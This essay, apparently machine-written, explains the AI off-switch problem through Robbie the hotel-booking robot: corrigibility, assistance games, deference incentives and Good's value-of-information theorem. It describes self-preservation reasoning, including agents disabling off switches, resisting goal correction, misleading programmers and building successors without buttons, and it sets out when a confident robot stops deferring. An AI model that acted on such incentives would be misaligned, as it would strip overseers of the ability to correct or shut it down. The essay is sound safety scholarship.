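# Accepting shutdown: uncertainty about the human's objective compared with having no objective

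## Objectives, uncertainty and the off switch

The off-switch problem is how to build a machine that lets people turn it off even when it is capable of stopping them. In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This works for a kettle, which cannot resist being unplugged. It becomes difficult with systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences, because shutdown is one of the consequences they can predict.

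Two of the remedies researchers have proposed start from nearly opposite ideas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues propose a machine that serves a person's wishes while remaining unsure what they are, so that it can learn about those wishes when the person tries to switch it off. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the research organisation LawZero are working on a system that makes predictions and has no preference about what happens next.

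### Expected utility

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, which includes thermostats and corporations as well as robots. Arguments about shutdown need a narrower definition, under which an agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to cause. Such a system needs a way to compare outcomes. Its objective, or utility function, provides one by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it calculates the action's expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

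Russell traces the idea to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money with an internal measure of value, which he called utility. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form. They showed that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, one can describe it as maximising the expected value of some utility function. One such condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

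A hotel booking shows the arithmetic. Quanta Magazine, in an account of Russell's work, describes a robot called Robbie that must decide whether to book an expensive room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie's estimate of what the room is worth to her runs from −40 to +60, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose that every value in the range is equally likely. Then there is a 40% chance that the room is a mistake, and the mistakes average −20. There is a 60% chance that she would be glad of it, and those cases average +30. The expected utility of booking is

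0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 30 = −8 + 18 = +10.

Booking is worth ten on average and doing nothing is worth zero, so Robbie will book if those are the only two options. But two times in five, Harriet ends up with a room she would rather not have.

### Why a fixed objective gives a reason to avoid shutdown

In a version without uncertainty about the objective, Robbie scores a booked room at +10 and no room at 0, whatever Harriet thinks. Robbie estimates a one in four probability that Harriet will press its off switch before the booking goes through. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. If it can disable the switch without losing any utility, its expected utility is 10, so it disables the switch. Robbie needs no fear of death or survival instinct to make this choice, because being switched off would prevent the booking.

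Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made this argument well known. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards winning chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that maximises expected wins acquires the subgoal of staying plugged in. It would also protect its goal by resisting an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Russell's shorter version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat in *The Off-Switch Game*.

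Learning that its makers intended a different objective does not by itself make a machine accept correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent with utility function U that learns its programmers intended a different function, U\*. The agent evaluates the proposed correction with its current function, U, and a future spent pursuing U\* usually scores poorly by U. It therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, and perhaps to mislead the people who would carry it out.

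Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot with no preference between existing and not existing must avoid shutdown when shutdown would block its goal. They are answering critics who say a machine will resist shutdown only if somebody programs it to preserve itself. Their answer seems right, but the argument establishes less than its more sensational versions suggest. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, admits exceptions, such as a machine with the "perverse" goal of turning itself off, though he thinks them irrelevant to most real systems. The incentive to resist is also limited. In the booking example it is worth 2.5 points, so if disabling the switch delayed Robbie enough to lose it 3 points, the same objective would lead it to leave the switch alone. Resistance must also be among the machine's options. Soares and colleagues point out that simple programs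 shut down without trouble when someone presses a button. The problem arises for a system that can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a second system that has no button.

The argument supports the claim that, for almost any objective, an agent that maximises it has some incentive to keep running. How strong that incentive is, and whether a given machine will act on it, depends on everything else in the machine's calculation. Omohundro also describes a chess robot that kills the roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. This outcome requires a robot with the means to kill, an objective that puts no negative weight on killing, and no easier way to stay on.

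### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues called the missing property corrigibility. They say a corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the problem. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

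Soares and colleagues then reduced the problem to a single shutdown button. An agent's utility function should make it shut down when someone presses the button, and give it no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It should also lead the agent to build only successors that obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should do its ordinary job. The condition about causing a press is there because a machine that gains from shutdown might do harm on purpose so that somebody switches it off. In 2015 they knew of no utility function that met all five conditions. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper of early 2026, still uses the same five as the test a design must pass.

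Later definitions differ in emphasis. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid proper goal updates or shutdown. Hudson is concerned with training, because a machine that has only half learned the intended goal may already have a reason to resist learning the rest. The definitions share a disposition to accept shutdown and correction without resisting, evading or provoking them.

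Soares and colleagues thought that penalising resistance was a poor approach. If an agent would gain from deceiving its programmers but is penalised for whatever its objective counts as "deception", it has a reason to search for ways of misleading them that the definition misses. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. It would be better to build a toaster that doesn't burn the bread, and likewise a machine that has no incentive to resist. This is why it matters what the machine's objective is and how much the machine knows about it.

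### Assistance games

Russell's group proposed replacing the robot's objective with the human's own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. The game's original name is abbreviated to CIRL, but researchers now usually call it an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique in which a program infers what someone is trying to achieve by watching her behavior.

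The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how likely each next state is, given the present state and what both players do. It also has a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which scores the state s and the two players' actions a_H and a_R. The parameter θ stands for the human's preferences. At the start, chance draws the initial state and θ from a prior, a probability distribution that both players know. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At every step both players observe the state and act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. Both therefore want to maximise the same quantity, the expected value of

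R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A robot can share a human's objective without copying her desires. If it watches her make coffee every morning, it should learn that she wants coffee, not come to want coffee for itself. The robot in the game "always has the fixed objective" of optimising reward for the human, and it uses what it learns about her to do so.

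The paper's example of how behaviour becomes evidence involves paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. The human can make two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Before the robot sees what the human makes, its average for θ is ½. It would therefore make 50 of each, which it expects to be worth 50, rather than 90 of one kind, which it expects to be worth 45.

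Suppose, though, that the human makes two staples and that, under the robot's model of her, she does so only when θ is below ⅓. The robot discards every higher value, and the average for θ under its posterior, the probabilities it holds after the evidence, is now ⅙. Ninety staples are now worth 90 × ⅚ = 75, against 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples. It reached this decision without an order, using only the two staples and a model of how preferences lead to choices.

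What the robot learns depends on that model. If it assumed that the human picks items at random, it would learn nothing from the two staples. The same holds for an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person who presses the switch with a bolt of lightning that cuts the power. Both stop the robot, but only the person's press depends on whether the robot's plan is good for her, so only the press can be evidence about the plan. They use this contrast to build the off-switch game, in which a robot may act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the human decide.

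### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

A machine that is uncertain about its objective is different from a machine that has none, though the literature sometimes encourages readers to confuse the two. The CIRL paper ends by advising designers not to put "a specific purpose into the machine at all", a few pages after giving its robot a fixed objective. These are compatible because the robot's fixed objective is to serve the human's good, without a fixed list of which outcomes are good.

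The first case is a Robbie with a known objective, meaning only that its calculation contains no doubt about how to score an outcome. Booking scores +10, and nothing Harriet does can change that. Russell calls building machines to optimise a fixed, known objective the standard model of AI, and Omohundro's argument applies directly to such machines.

A Robbie that is unsure of its objective works with the whole range from −40 to +60. It still has an objective, which is to do whatever is in fact good for Harriet. It still ranks its options and takes the best one, and it has a reason to guard against lightning if the room looks worth booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, as long as Robbie can get no further evidence, replacing the range of possible objectives with its average leaves its behaviour exactly the same. A Robbie with a range that averages +10 and a Robbie certain of +10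 behave differently only when the unsure one can learn something from Harriet's behaviour.

The agent must also be uncertain about the right thing. Soares and colleagues, writing before the assistance game appeared, imagined an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction but unsure how to do so. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it had no doubt that it should drug them. They called the example overly simplistic, and an assistance-game robot has a better objective. Still, the example shows that uncertainty about its utility function is not enough to make a machine safe.

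Ranking all outcomes equally is different from being uncertain about the human's objective. If Robbie scores every outcome at 5, then booking the room, leaving it, disabling the switch and handing Harriet the switch all have an expected utility of 5, and the objective cannot choose among them. Robbie has no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to book a room or leave the switch alone, so the choice depends on how ties are broken. This indifference is also fragile. If a booked room scores even a hundredth of a point more, Omohundro's argument applies again, though the incentive to resist shutdown is tiny. Total indifference also differs from indifference about the switch alone, which would still let Robbie care about hotel rooms.

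Finally, a system might not select its outputs for their outcomes at all. On the numbers above, a predictor asked how likely it is that Harriet would be glad of the room should return 0.6. It returns 0.6 rather than 0.9 because 0.6 fits the evidence, and what Harriet will do on reading the number plays no part in that choice. An agent that scored booked rooms highly might return 0.9, because that answer gets rooms booked. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the LawZero group's overview of its design, similarly defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed by this definition because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained simply to match its observations is not, but doubling the weight on one class gives it a preference. The condition concerns only how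 a system arrives at its answers, so a predictor can meet it even if its answers have large effects and it is able to describe those effects.

When an agent that is unsure of the human's objective accepts shutdown, it does so because it has more to learn about the person at the switch. The self-preservation argument does not apply to a system that never selects outputs for their outcomes, so such a system might accept shutdown even without any uncertainty about what people want. It is unclear whether this removes the dependence on uncertainty or moves it elsewhere, into the training or into whatever acts on the system's predictions. Harriet also loses some help, because a system that only tells her a probability is 0.6 does not book a room for her.

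## The hotel-booking assistant: deferring to a person who judges correctly

In the off-switch game, Robbie is considering booking the expensive room and chooses once among three options. It can book immediately without consulting Harriet. It can switch itself off, in which case nobody books anything. Or it can defer by telling Harriet its plan and waiting for her answer. Harriet moves only if Robbie defers, and she then either lets the booking go ahead or switches Robbie off.

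Hadfield-Menell and colleagues score each outcome by what it is worth to Harriet, and Robbie's score is always the same as hers. If U stands for the value of the room to her, and having no room counts as 0, the payoffs are these:

| Robbie's move | Harriet refuses | Harriet approves |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Book at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The row for booking at once has the same entry twice because Harriet's opinion makes no difference if Robbie acts without letting her decide. This move covers any action that takes the decision away from her, including disabling the off switch.

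Harriet knows U and Robbie doesn't, as in any assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she can't write her preferences down. If she could, she could give Robbie the number and he would have no reason to ask her. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the model fits any case in which an agent can pass a decision to a person, even if there is no literal switch.

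The game makes several simplifying assumptions. There is no penalty for asking or for disabling the switch, Robbie can't follow up with a cheaper hotel, and the game ends after one booking. In the simplest version, Harriet also always judges correctly, approving whenever U is zero or more and refusing whenever it is negative, and she never presses the wrong button.

### What asking is worth

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through Russell's hotel example with the range from −40 to +60, for which booking at once is worth 10. If Robbie defers, there is a 60% chance that Harriet approves, and the rooms she approves are worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Deferring is therefore worth

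0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The 8 extra points come entirely from the bookings Harriet stops, which would have lost her 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average. Robbie gets no points for obedience. It does better by asking because Harriet stops the bad bookings and allows the good ones.

Neth then makes Robbie more confident by shifting the range to run from −10 to +90. Robbie now thinks there is a 90% chance that Harriet would be glad to have the room. Booking at once is worth 40. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5, so Robbie should still ask, but asking gains only half a point.

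### The deference incentive

To write this down in general, let π be the probability that Harriet lets the booking proceed. It can depend on U, and if she has any sense it does. Deferring gives U when she approves and 0 when she refuses, so its expected value is E[πU], where E stands for the average under Robbie's beliefs. Without Harriet, the best Robbie can do is the larger of E[U], from booking, and 0, from switching itself off. The deference incentive is the difference:

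Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0).

Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of two differences, so the same quantity is

Δ = min(E[πU] − E[U], E[πU]) = min(E[−(1 − π)U], E[πU]).

E[−(1 − π)U] is what Robbie gains by deferring instead of booking at once, which is the losses Harriet prevents minus any gains she blocks. E[πU] is what Robbie gains by deferring instead of switching itself off. With the range from −40 to +60, these are 8 and 18, and Δ is 8.

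Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concerns a faultless human. It has two parts:

- Δ is never negative, whatever Robbie believes about U.
- If Robbie gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, Δ is greater than zero, and deferring is the only best move.

The proof is short. A faultless Harriet has π = 1 when U is zero or more and π = 0 when U is negative. So πU equals U for the good rooms and 0 for the bad ones, while −(1 − π)U equals 0 for the good rooms and −U, a positive number, for the bad ones. Putting these into the formula gives

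Δ = min(Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]).

Each product is a probability times an average that can't be negative, so the smaller product can't be negative. If Robbie thinks both signs are possible, both products are positive, and so is Δ.

The first part also follows without any averaging. Deferring to a faultless Harriet gives U when U is positive and 0 when it isn't, or max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as much as either booking or switching off would have given. The result therefore holds whatever the shape of Robbie's belief about U, and even if Robbie doesn't maximise expected utility, so long as it never passes over an option that does at least as well in every case and better in some.

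Wängberg and colleagues allow Robbie to have any beliefs about U, and reduce those beliefs to the probability that U is zero or more and the average value of U on each side of zero. A Robbie that gives 60% probability to exactly +30 and 40% to exactly −20 therefore has the same Δ of 8 as the Robbie with the whole range.

Deferring to Harriet helps only if her answer is related to U. If a biased coin replaced her and came up yes 60% of the time, deferring to it would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 Robbie gets by booking. Harriet also says yes 60% of the time, but deferring to her is worth 18, because she says yes to the right rooms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting on a random event independent of U is worth a fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

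### Why Robbie doesn't switch itself off

Robbie has no reason to switch itself off, even though it is uncertain about its purpose. Switching off is worth 0. If Harriet always judges correctly, deferring to her is worth E[πU], which is never less than 0 because she approves only the rooms she would be glad of.

This remains true when the booking looks like a bad idea. If the range runs from −60 to +40 instead of −40 to +60, booking at once is worth −10, and without Harriet the best Robbie can do is switch itself off, which is worth 0. But there is a 40% chance that she wants the room, and the rooms she wants are worth 20 on average, so asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8. Robbie therefore asks, even though it expects her to say no. Δ is 8 for both ranges, but the gain now comes from making good bookings that Robbie would have missed, rather than from stopping bad ones.

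Other approaches to the off switch do worse on this point, or give up on it deliberately. Wängberg and colleagues mention a design in which the agent prefers being shut down, so it turns itself off as soon as it can do damage. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the earlier work of Soares and colleagues achieves, at best, a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Robbie strictly prefers asking Harriet to either of these as long as it is unsure whether the room is good or bad. Shutting itself down is as good as asking only if Robbie is sure Harriet would refuse, since both then have the same result.

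### Good's theorem on the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Robbie's reasoning "exactly analogous" to a well-known theorem about the value of information, usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. It states that someone who can make a free observation before choosing should expect to do at least as well by making it as by choosing without it.

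*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action than one based on less. Others had found the answer before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the proof in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

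The hotel is enough to show how the proof works. Treat Harriet's answer as the observation, and write in each cell what an action contributes to Robbie's expected utility, that is, the probability of the answer times the average value of the action given that answer:

| | Harriet says yes | Harriet says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.4 × (−20) = −8 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

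A Robbie that chooses before hearing her must pick a row and take its total, and the better row is worth 10. If it hears her first, it can pick the better cell in each column, which gives 18 + 0 = 18. Picking cell by cell can never come to less than picking a row, because one is always free to pick the same row every time. With any number of actions j and observations k, and f(j, k) for the entry in each cell, this becomes

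Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

and Good's theorem is this inequality with the right expected utilities filled in. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the gain is zero only when the same action is best whatever one observes, or when one is already certain what the observation will be. This corresponds to the second part of Theorem 1. If Harriet might say yes and might say no, and the answer would change what Robbie should do, then asking is worth something.

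Skyrms also notes that the proof assumes the observation doesn't change the thing observed. His example is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The assumption could fail in a milder way in Harriet's case. Neth points out that a proposal might change a person's preferences, so hearing about the spa may change how much Harriet values the room.

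The proof also assumes the decision-maker is certain that it will conditionalise on what it learns, meaning that it will adopt the probabilities it already held on the supposition that the evidence was true, and that it will then choose the best action. Neth doubts that an advanced AI system would be certain of this. Exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable, and any physical system can malfunction, so a system that understood itself realistically would assign some probability to updating wrongly. It can sometimes be rational for such a system to refuse free information. Neth adds that the theorem can fail for decision-makers that give extra weight to the worst case, since evidence occasionally misleads, and for those whose uncertainty is too vague to express in exact probabilities.

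These are fair objections to the claim that AI systems will always want to learn, but they weaken Theorem 1 much less, so long as Harriet is faultless and her answer is binding. When Robbie defers, it hands over the decision, so it doesn't have to update on anything and can't book after Harriet says no. It gets max(U, 0) in every case, so deferring suits Robbie whether it is cautious or bold. Neth accepts in a footnote that the worry about avoiding information depends on Robbie hearing the answer and then making its own choice.

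The analogy between deferring and making an observation is therefore less exact than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest. Someone who makes an observation keeps all the options they had before, whereas a robot that defers gives up the option of ignoring the answer. Deferring and learning have the same value only if Harriet's answers are always right, because the option of ignoring them is then worthless. In that case, Robbie also couldn't do better by disabling the switch and learning about her tastes some other way, because deferring already gets him max(U, 0), the same as a robot with perfect knowledge of U would get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the lack of any other source of information as an important limitation of their model, but it makes no difference here.

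### How the incentive fades with confidence

Theorem 1 guarantees that an unsure Robbie gains something by asking, but it doesn't give the amount. When Robbie expects booking to be better than not booking, the gain, Δ, is the chance that the room is a mistake times the average size of the mistake. For a range 100 points wide that reaches down to −L, where L is no more than 50, Δ is L²/200. This gives the 8 points for a range starting at −40 and the half point for a range starting at −10. For a Robbie that is 99% sure, with a range from −1 to +99, the gain is 0.005 points. Cutting the chance of a mistake to a quarter cuts the gain to a sixteenth, because the remaining mistakes are smaller as well as rarer.

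In those examples Robbie grows confident because the room looks better on average. It could also grow confident by narrowing its estimate without changing the average. To study this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot a normal belief, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write φ for the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ for the area to the left of it. The average of max(U, 0) is then

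μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, derive a more general formula that reduces to this one when the human makes no errors and the alternative is worth exactly 0. If μ is positive, Robbie's best move without Harriet is to book, so one subtracts μ. Since 1 − Φ(x) = Φ(−x), what remains is σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ). If μ is negative one subtracts 0, and the result has the same form with the sign of μ reversed. Both cases fit in one line:

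Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

For an action with an average value of 1, the numbers are:

| σ | Chance that the action is bad for her | Average loss when it is bad | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |

Halving σ from 2 to 1 leaves about a fifth of the incentive to defer. Halving it again leaves about a twentieth of that, and Δ is roughly two millionths at σ = 0.25. Strictly speaking, a little uncertainty is enough to keep a machine deferential under Theorem 1, but the incentive can become so small that almost any other consideration outweighs it.

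If Robbie's belief is normal with σ above zero, Δ never reaches 0, because a bell curve gives some probability to every negative value. Under other beliefs, Δ can be 0 even though Robbie is uncertain. Suppose Robbie thinks the room is worth somewhere between 0 and 20 to Harriet, with the average still 10. It is unsure of her preferences, but she would say yes in every case, so asking gains nothing. Robbie has a reason to defer only when it doubts which option is better for her, not just how much better.

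The general formula of Benavoli and colleagues also illustrates this, because it lets the robot be unsure about the alternative too. Suppose the alternative is a friend's sofa. The relevant spread is then that of the difference in value between the room and the sofa. If Robbie doesn't know how much Harriet minds where she sleeps, but the answer would raise or lower both values by the same amount, the doubts cancel and Robbie has no reason to ask.

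### What happens at certainty

Now suppose Robbie is certain that the room is worth +10. It also believes Harriet always judges correctly, so it is certain that she will approve. Deferring and booking at once are both worth 10, so Δ is 0. If Robbie is instead certain that the room is worth −20, it expects her to refuse, so deferring and switching itself off are both worth 0. In both cases Robbie is indifferent between deferring and the best alternative, so it has no incentive to resist.

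The Robbie with a fixed objective was also certain of +10, but it gained by disabling its switch because it thought Harriet might press the switch anyway. A Robbie that believes Harriet always judges correctly sees no chance of that, so it has no reason to disable the switch.

Indifference is a weak guarantee, though, because anything can break the tie. Benavoli and colleagues add a cost of communication and find that a robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a faultless human. If a phone call makes Harriet's evening worse by 1 point, a Robbie with the range from −40 to +60 should still call her, because asking gains 8 points. A Robbie with the range from −10 to +90 should not call, because asking gains only half a point, and neither should a Robbie that is certain of +10, because asking gains nothing.

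Benavoli and colleagues conclude that with such a cost, a robot that is certain will always disable the off switch. This overstates what their algebra shows. They count every decision not to defer as disabling the switch because the game has a single move for both, but booking a hotel without ringing first is very different from disabling a switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest adding a cost for disabling the switch as a natural extension of the game. If the game also treated acting without asking as a separate move, even a tiny cost for disabling the switch would lead a Robbie that is certain to book the room and leave the switch alone.

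Robbie may also be certain and wrong. Its beliefs then give it no reason to prefer asking over booking, so it could break the tie either way. If the room is really worth −20, a Robbie that asks will hear "no" and stop, while a Robbie that books will lose Harriet 20 points.

The tie also requires Robbie to trust Harriet completely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show, as a corollary of Theorem 1, that if a robot is certain of the human's objective, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational. If Robbie is certain that a room is worth +10, but Harriet approves good rooms only three times in four, Δ is 0.75 × 10 − 10 = −2.5. This is the same 2.5 points that the Robbie with a fixed objective stood to gain by disabling its switch.

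## The toddler in the driverless car: deferring to people who make mistakes

Once Harriet can be wrong, Robbie's reason to ask her depends on how often she is wrong and on how sure Robbie already is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think a responsible car would not offer the toddler an off switch. The car has little doubt that its task is to drive safely to the school, and the toddler would struggle to understand a fault in the driving, let alone respond to it sensibly. They add that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning.

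### A machine with no doubts

If Robbie knows that the room is worth exactly u, there is nothing to average, and the definition of Δ becomes

Δ = π(u) × u − max(u, 0),

where π(u) is the chance that Harriet approves a room of that value. For a good room, Δ is −(1 − π(u)) × u, which is the value she throws away by refusing. For a bad room, Δ is π(u) × u. This is negative because u is negative, and it measures the damage she does by approving. Neither can be above zero, and each reaches zero only if Harriet is sure to choose correctly.

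The preprint of *The Off-Switch Game* assigns these two expressions to the wrong cases. This would give a robot that has no uncertainty a reason to consult a human who makes mistakes, which contradicts the corollary the expressions are meant to prove. The proof of Theorem 2 contains a similar slip, discussed below, but it does not affect the theorem.

If a safe arrival is worth 100 points and the toddler would hit the switch half the time, showing the switch lowers the car's expected score by 50 points. If the toddler would hit it only once in a thousand trips, showing it still lowers the expected score by 0.1 points.

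### Noisily rational people

Most people judge better than toddlers, and most machines ought to be less certain than the car. To study the cases in between, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a noisily rational human, who usually chooses what is better for her and errs more often when little is at stake. She approves with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how noisy her choices are, in the same points as U. A Harriet with β = 10 approves a room worth +30 to her 95% of the time, but a room worth +5 only 62% of the time. She approves a room worth −20 about 12% of the time. As β shrinks towards 0 she becomes faultless, and as it grows without limit she becomes a fair coin.

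Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a very simple kind of suboptimality. It is also a generous assumption about people, because it makes serious mistakes rare. The formula is a poor fit for someone who signs a ruinous contract without reading it.

### What Theorem 2 measures

If Robbie's belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Theorem 2 gives the deference incentive as

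Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

In the second term, C is a correction, in which Harriet overrides what Robbie would have done on its own best guess. A correction is a refusal if μ is positive, since Robbie would have booked, and an approval if μ is negative. The product |μ|Pr(C) is the loss Robbie would expect if these corrections came at random.

The first term is what Robbie gains because Harriet's answers aren't random. In it, π′ is the slope of Harriet's approval curve, or how quickly her chance of saying yes rises as the room gets better. E[π′] is the average of that slope over the values Robbie thinks possible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as a loose measure of her rationality. For a noisily rational person it equals E[π(1 − π)]/β, which is small if her choices are very noisy or if she nearly always gives the same answer. The term also includes the factor σ², so her judgement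 is worth more to a robot with more to learn.

The proof uses an identity for normal variables, E[πU] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. Substituting this into the definition of Δ and subtracting the larger of μ and 0 gives the theorem. A faultless Harriet's approval curve jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so its average slope is the height of Robbie's bell curve at that point. The term σ²E[π′] then equals σφ(μ/σ), and the theorem reduces to the formula for a faultless human.

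The theorem needs a normal belief less than it appears to. For any belief at all, E[πU] equals μE[π] plus the covariance of π and U, which measures how far Harriet's approval and the room's value rise and fall together. Therefore

Δ = Cov(π, U) − |μ|Pr(C)

holds generally, and a normal belief only allows one to write the covariance as σ²E[π′]. This version works for the hotel, where Robbie treats every value in a range as equally likely:

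| Robbie's range | Who answers | Covariance | Loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | Faultless Harriet | 12.0 | 4.0 | +8.0 |
| −40 to +60 | Harriet with β = 10 | 10.5 | 4.0 | +6.5 |
| −40 to +60 | Coin that says yes 60% of the time | 0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| −10 to +90 | Faultless Harriet | 4.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| −10 to +90 | Harriet with β = 10 | 4.8 | 5.3 | −0.5 |

Pressing the switch at random, as the coin does, gives a covariance of zero, so only the loss remains. Δ can reach zero only if μ is 0 or if the coin is certain to pick what Robbie would have picked anyway. A person who refuses everything is just as useless, because her refusals don't depend on the room either. Someone who tends to approve bad rooms and refuse good ones is worse than the coin, because her covariance is negative.

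The same Harriet, with β = 10, is well worth asking when Robbie is unsure but not when he is confident. When he is confident, her covariance is slightly higher than a faultless Harriet's, because she hesitates over rooms worth a little more than nothing as well as rooms worth a little less. But she also refuses 13% of the time instead of 10%, and this outweighs the higher covariance because Robbie expects the average room to be worth 40.

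If μ is 0, the second term vanishes and asking is best no matter how noisy Harriet's answers are, as long as she is more likely to say yes to better rooms. If μ is negative, Robbie will switch itself off when it doesn't trust her enough. The result that Robbie never prefers to switch itself off therefore assumes that Harriet makes no mistakes. If she can make them, Robbie might expect her to approve something she'd regret.

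### How many mistakes Robbie can tolerate

Neth uses a simpler model of error, in which Harriet's answer has the same probability ε of being wrong whatever is at stake. He suggests that a machine might expect such errors because it could mishear "yes" as "no" over a bad line, or because Harriet could be lying, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceiving herself about what she wants. Neth doubts that designing a robot to ignore these possibilities would work. A robot needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and one that couldn't consider that an answer might be misleading would be seriously handicapped.

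Take Neth's confident Robbie, whose range runs from −10 to +90. There is a 90% chance that the room is good, with an average value of 45, and a 10% chance that it is bad, with an average of −5. Harriet approves a good room with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking at once is worth 40. Deferring is better only if 41ε is less than 0.5, where ε is Harriet's error rate, so she must be wrong less than about 1.2% of the time. If Robbie thinks she gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, it books without asking.

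To see the general rule, let p be the probability that an action is good, G its average gain if it is good, and L its average loss if it is bad. Compared with acting at once, asking loses pεG through good actions that the human wrongly refuses. It saves (1 − p)(1 − ε)L through bad actions that she rightly refuses. A robot that would otherwise act should therefore defer only if

ε/(1 − ε) < (1 − p)L / (pG).

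The right-hand side compares the losses the robot expects from acting with the gains it expects. For the hotel ranges, with every value equally likely, it gives these limits:

| Robbie's range | Chance that the room is a mistake | Highest error rate at which Robbie asks |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 40% | 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 10% | 1.2% |
| −1 to +99 | 1% | 0.01% |

Unless Harriet is perfectly reliable, Robbie stops asking her once he is confident enough. Neth likewise points out that his example can be adapted to any error rate above zero by making the robot surer that booking is right.

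For a robot that would otherwise do nothing, the ratio on the right is inverted. If the plan's value ranges from −90 to +10, deferring is worth 0.5 − 41ε and switching off is worth 0. When her error rate ε is above the same 1.2%, Robbie drops the plan without mentioning it to her.

If the average loss from a bad room were 100 rather than 5, and nothing else changed, Robbie would tolerate an error rate of almost 20%. So a confident robot still has a substantial reason to ask before doing something that could be disastrous, provided its estimates include the potential loss.

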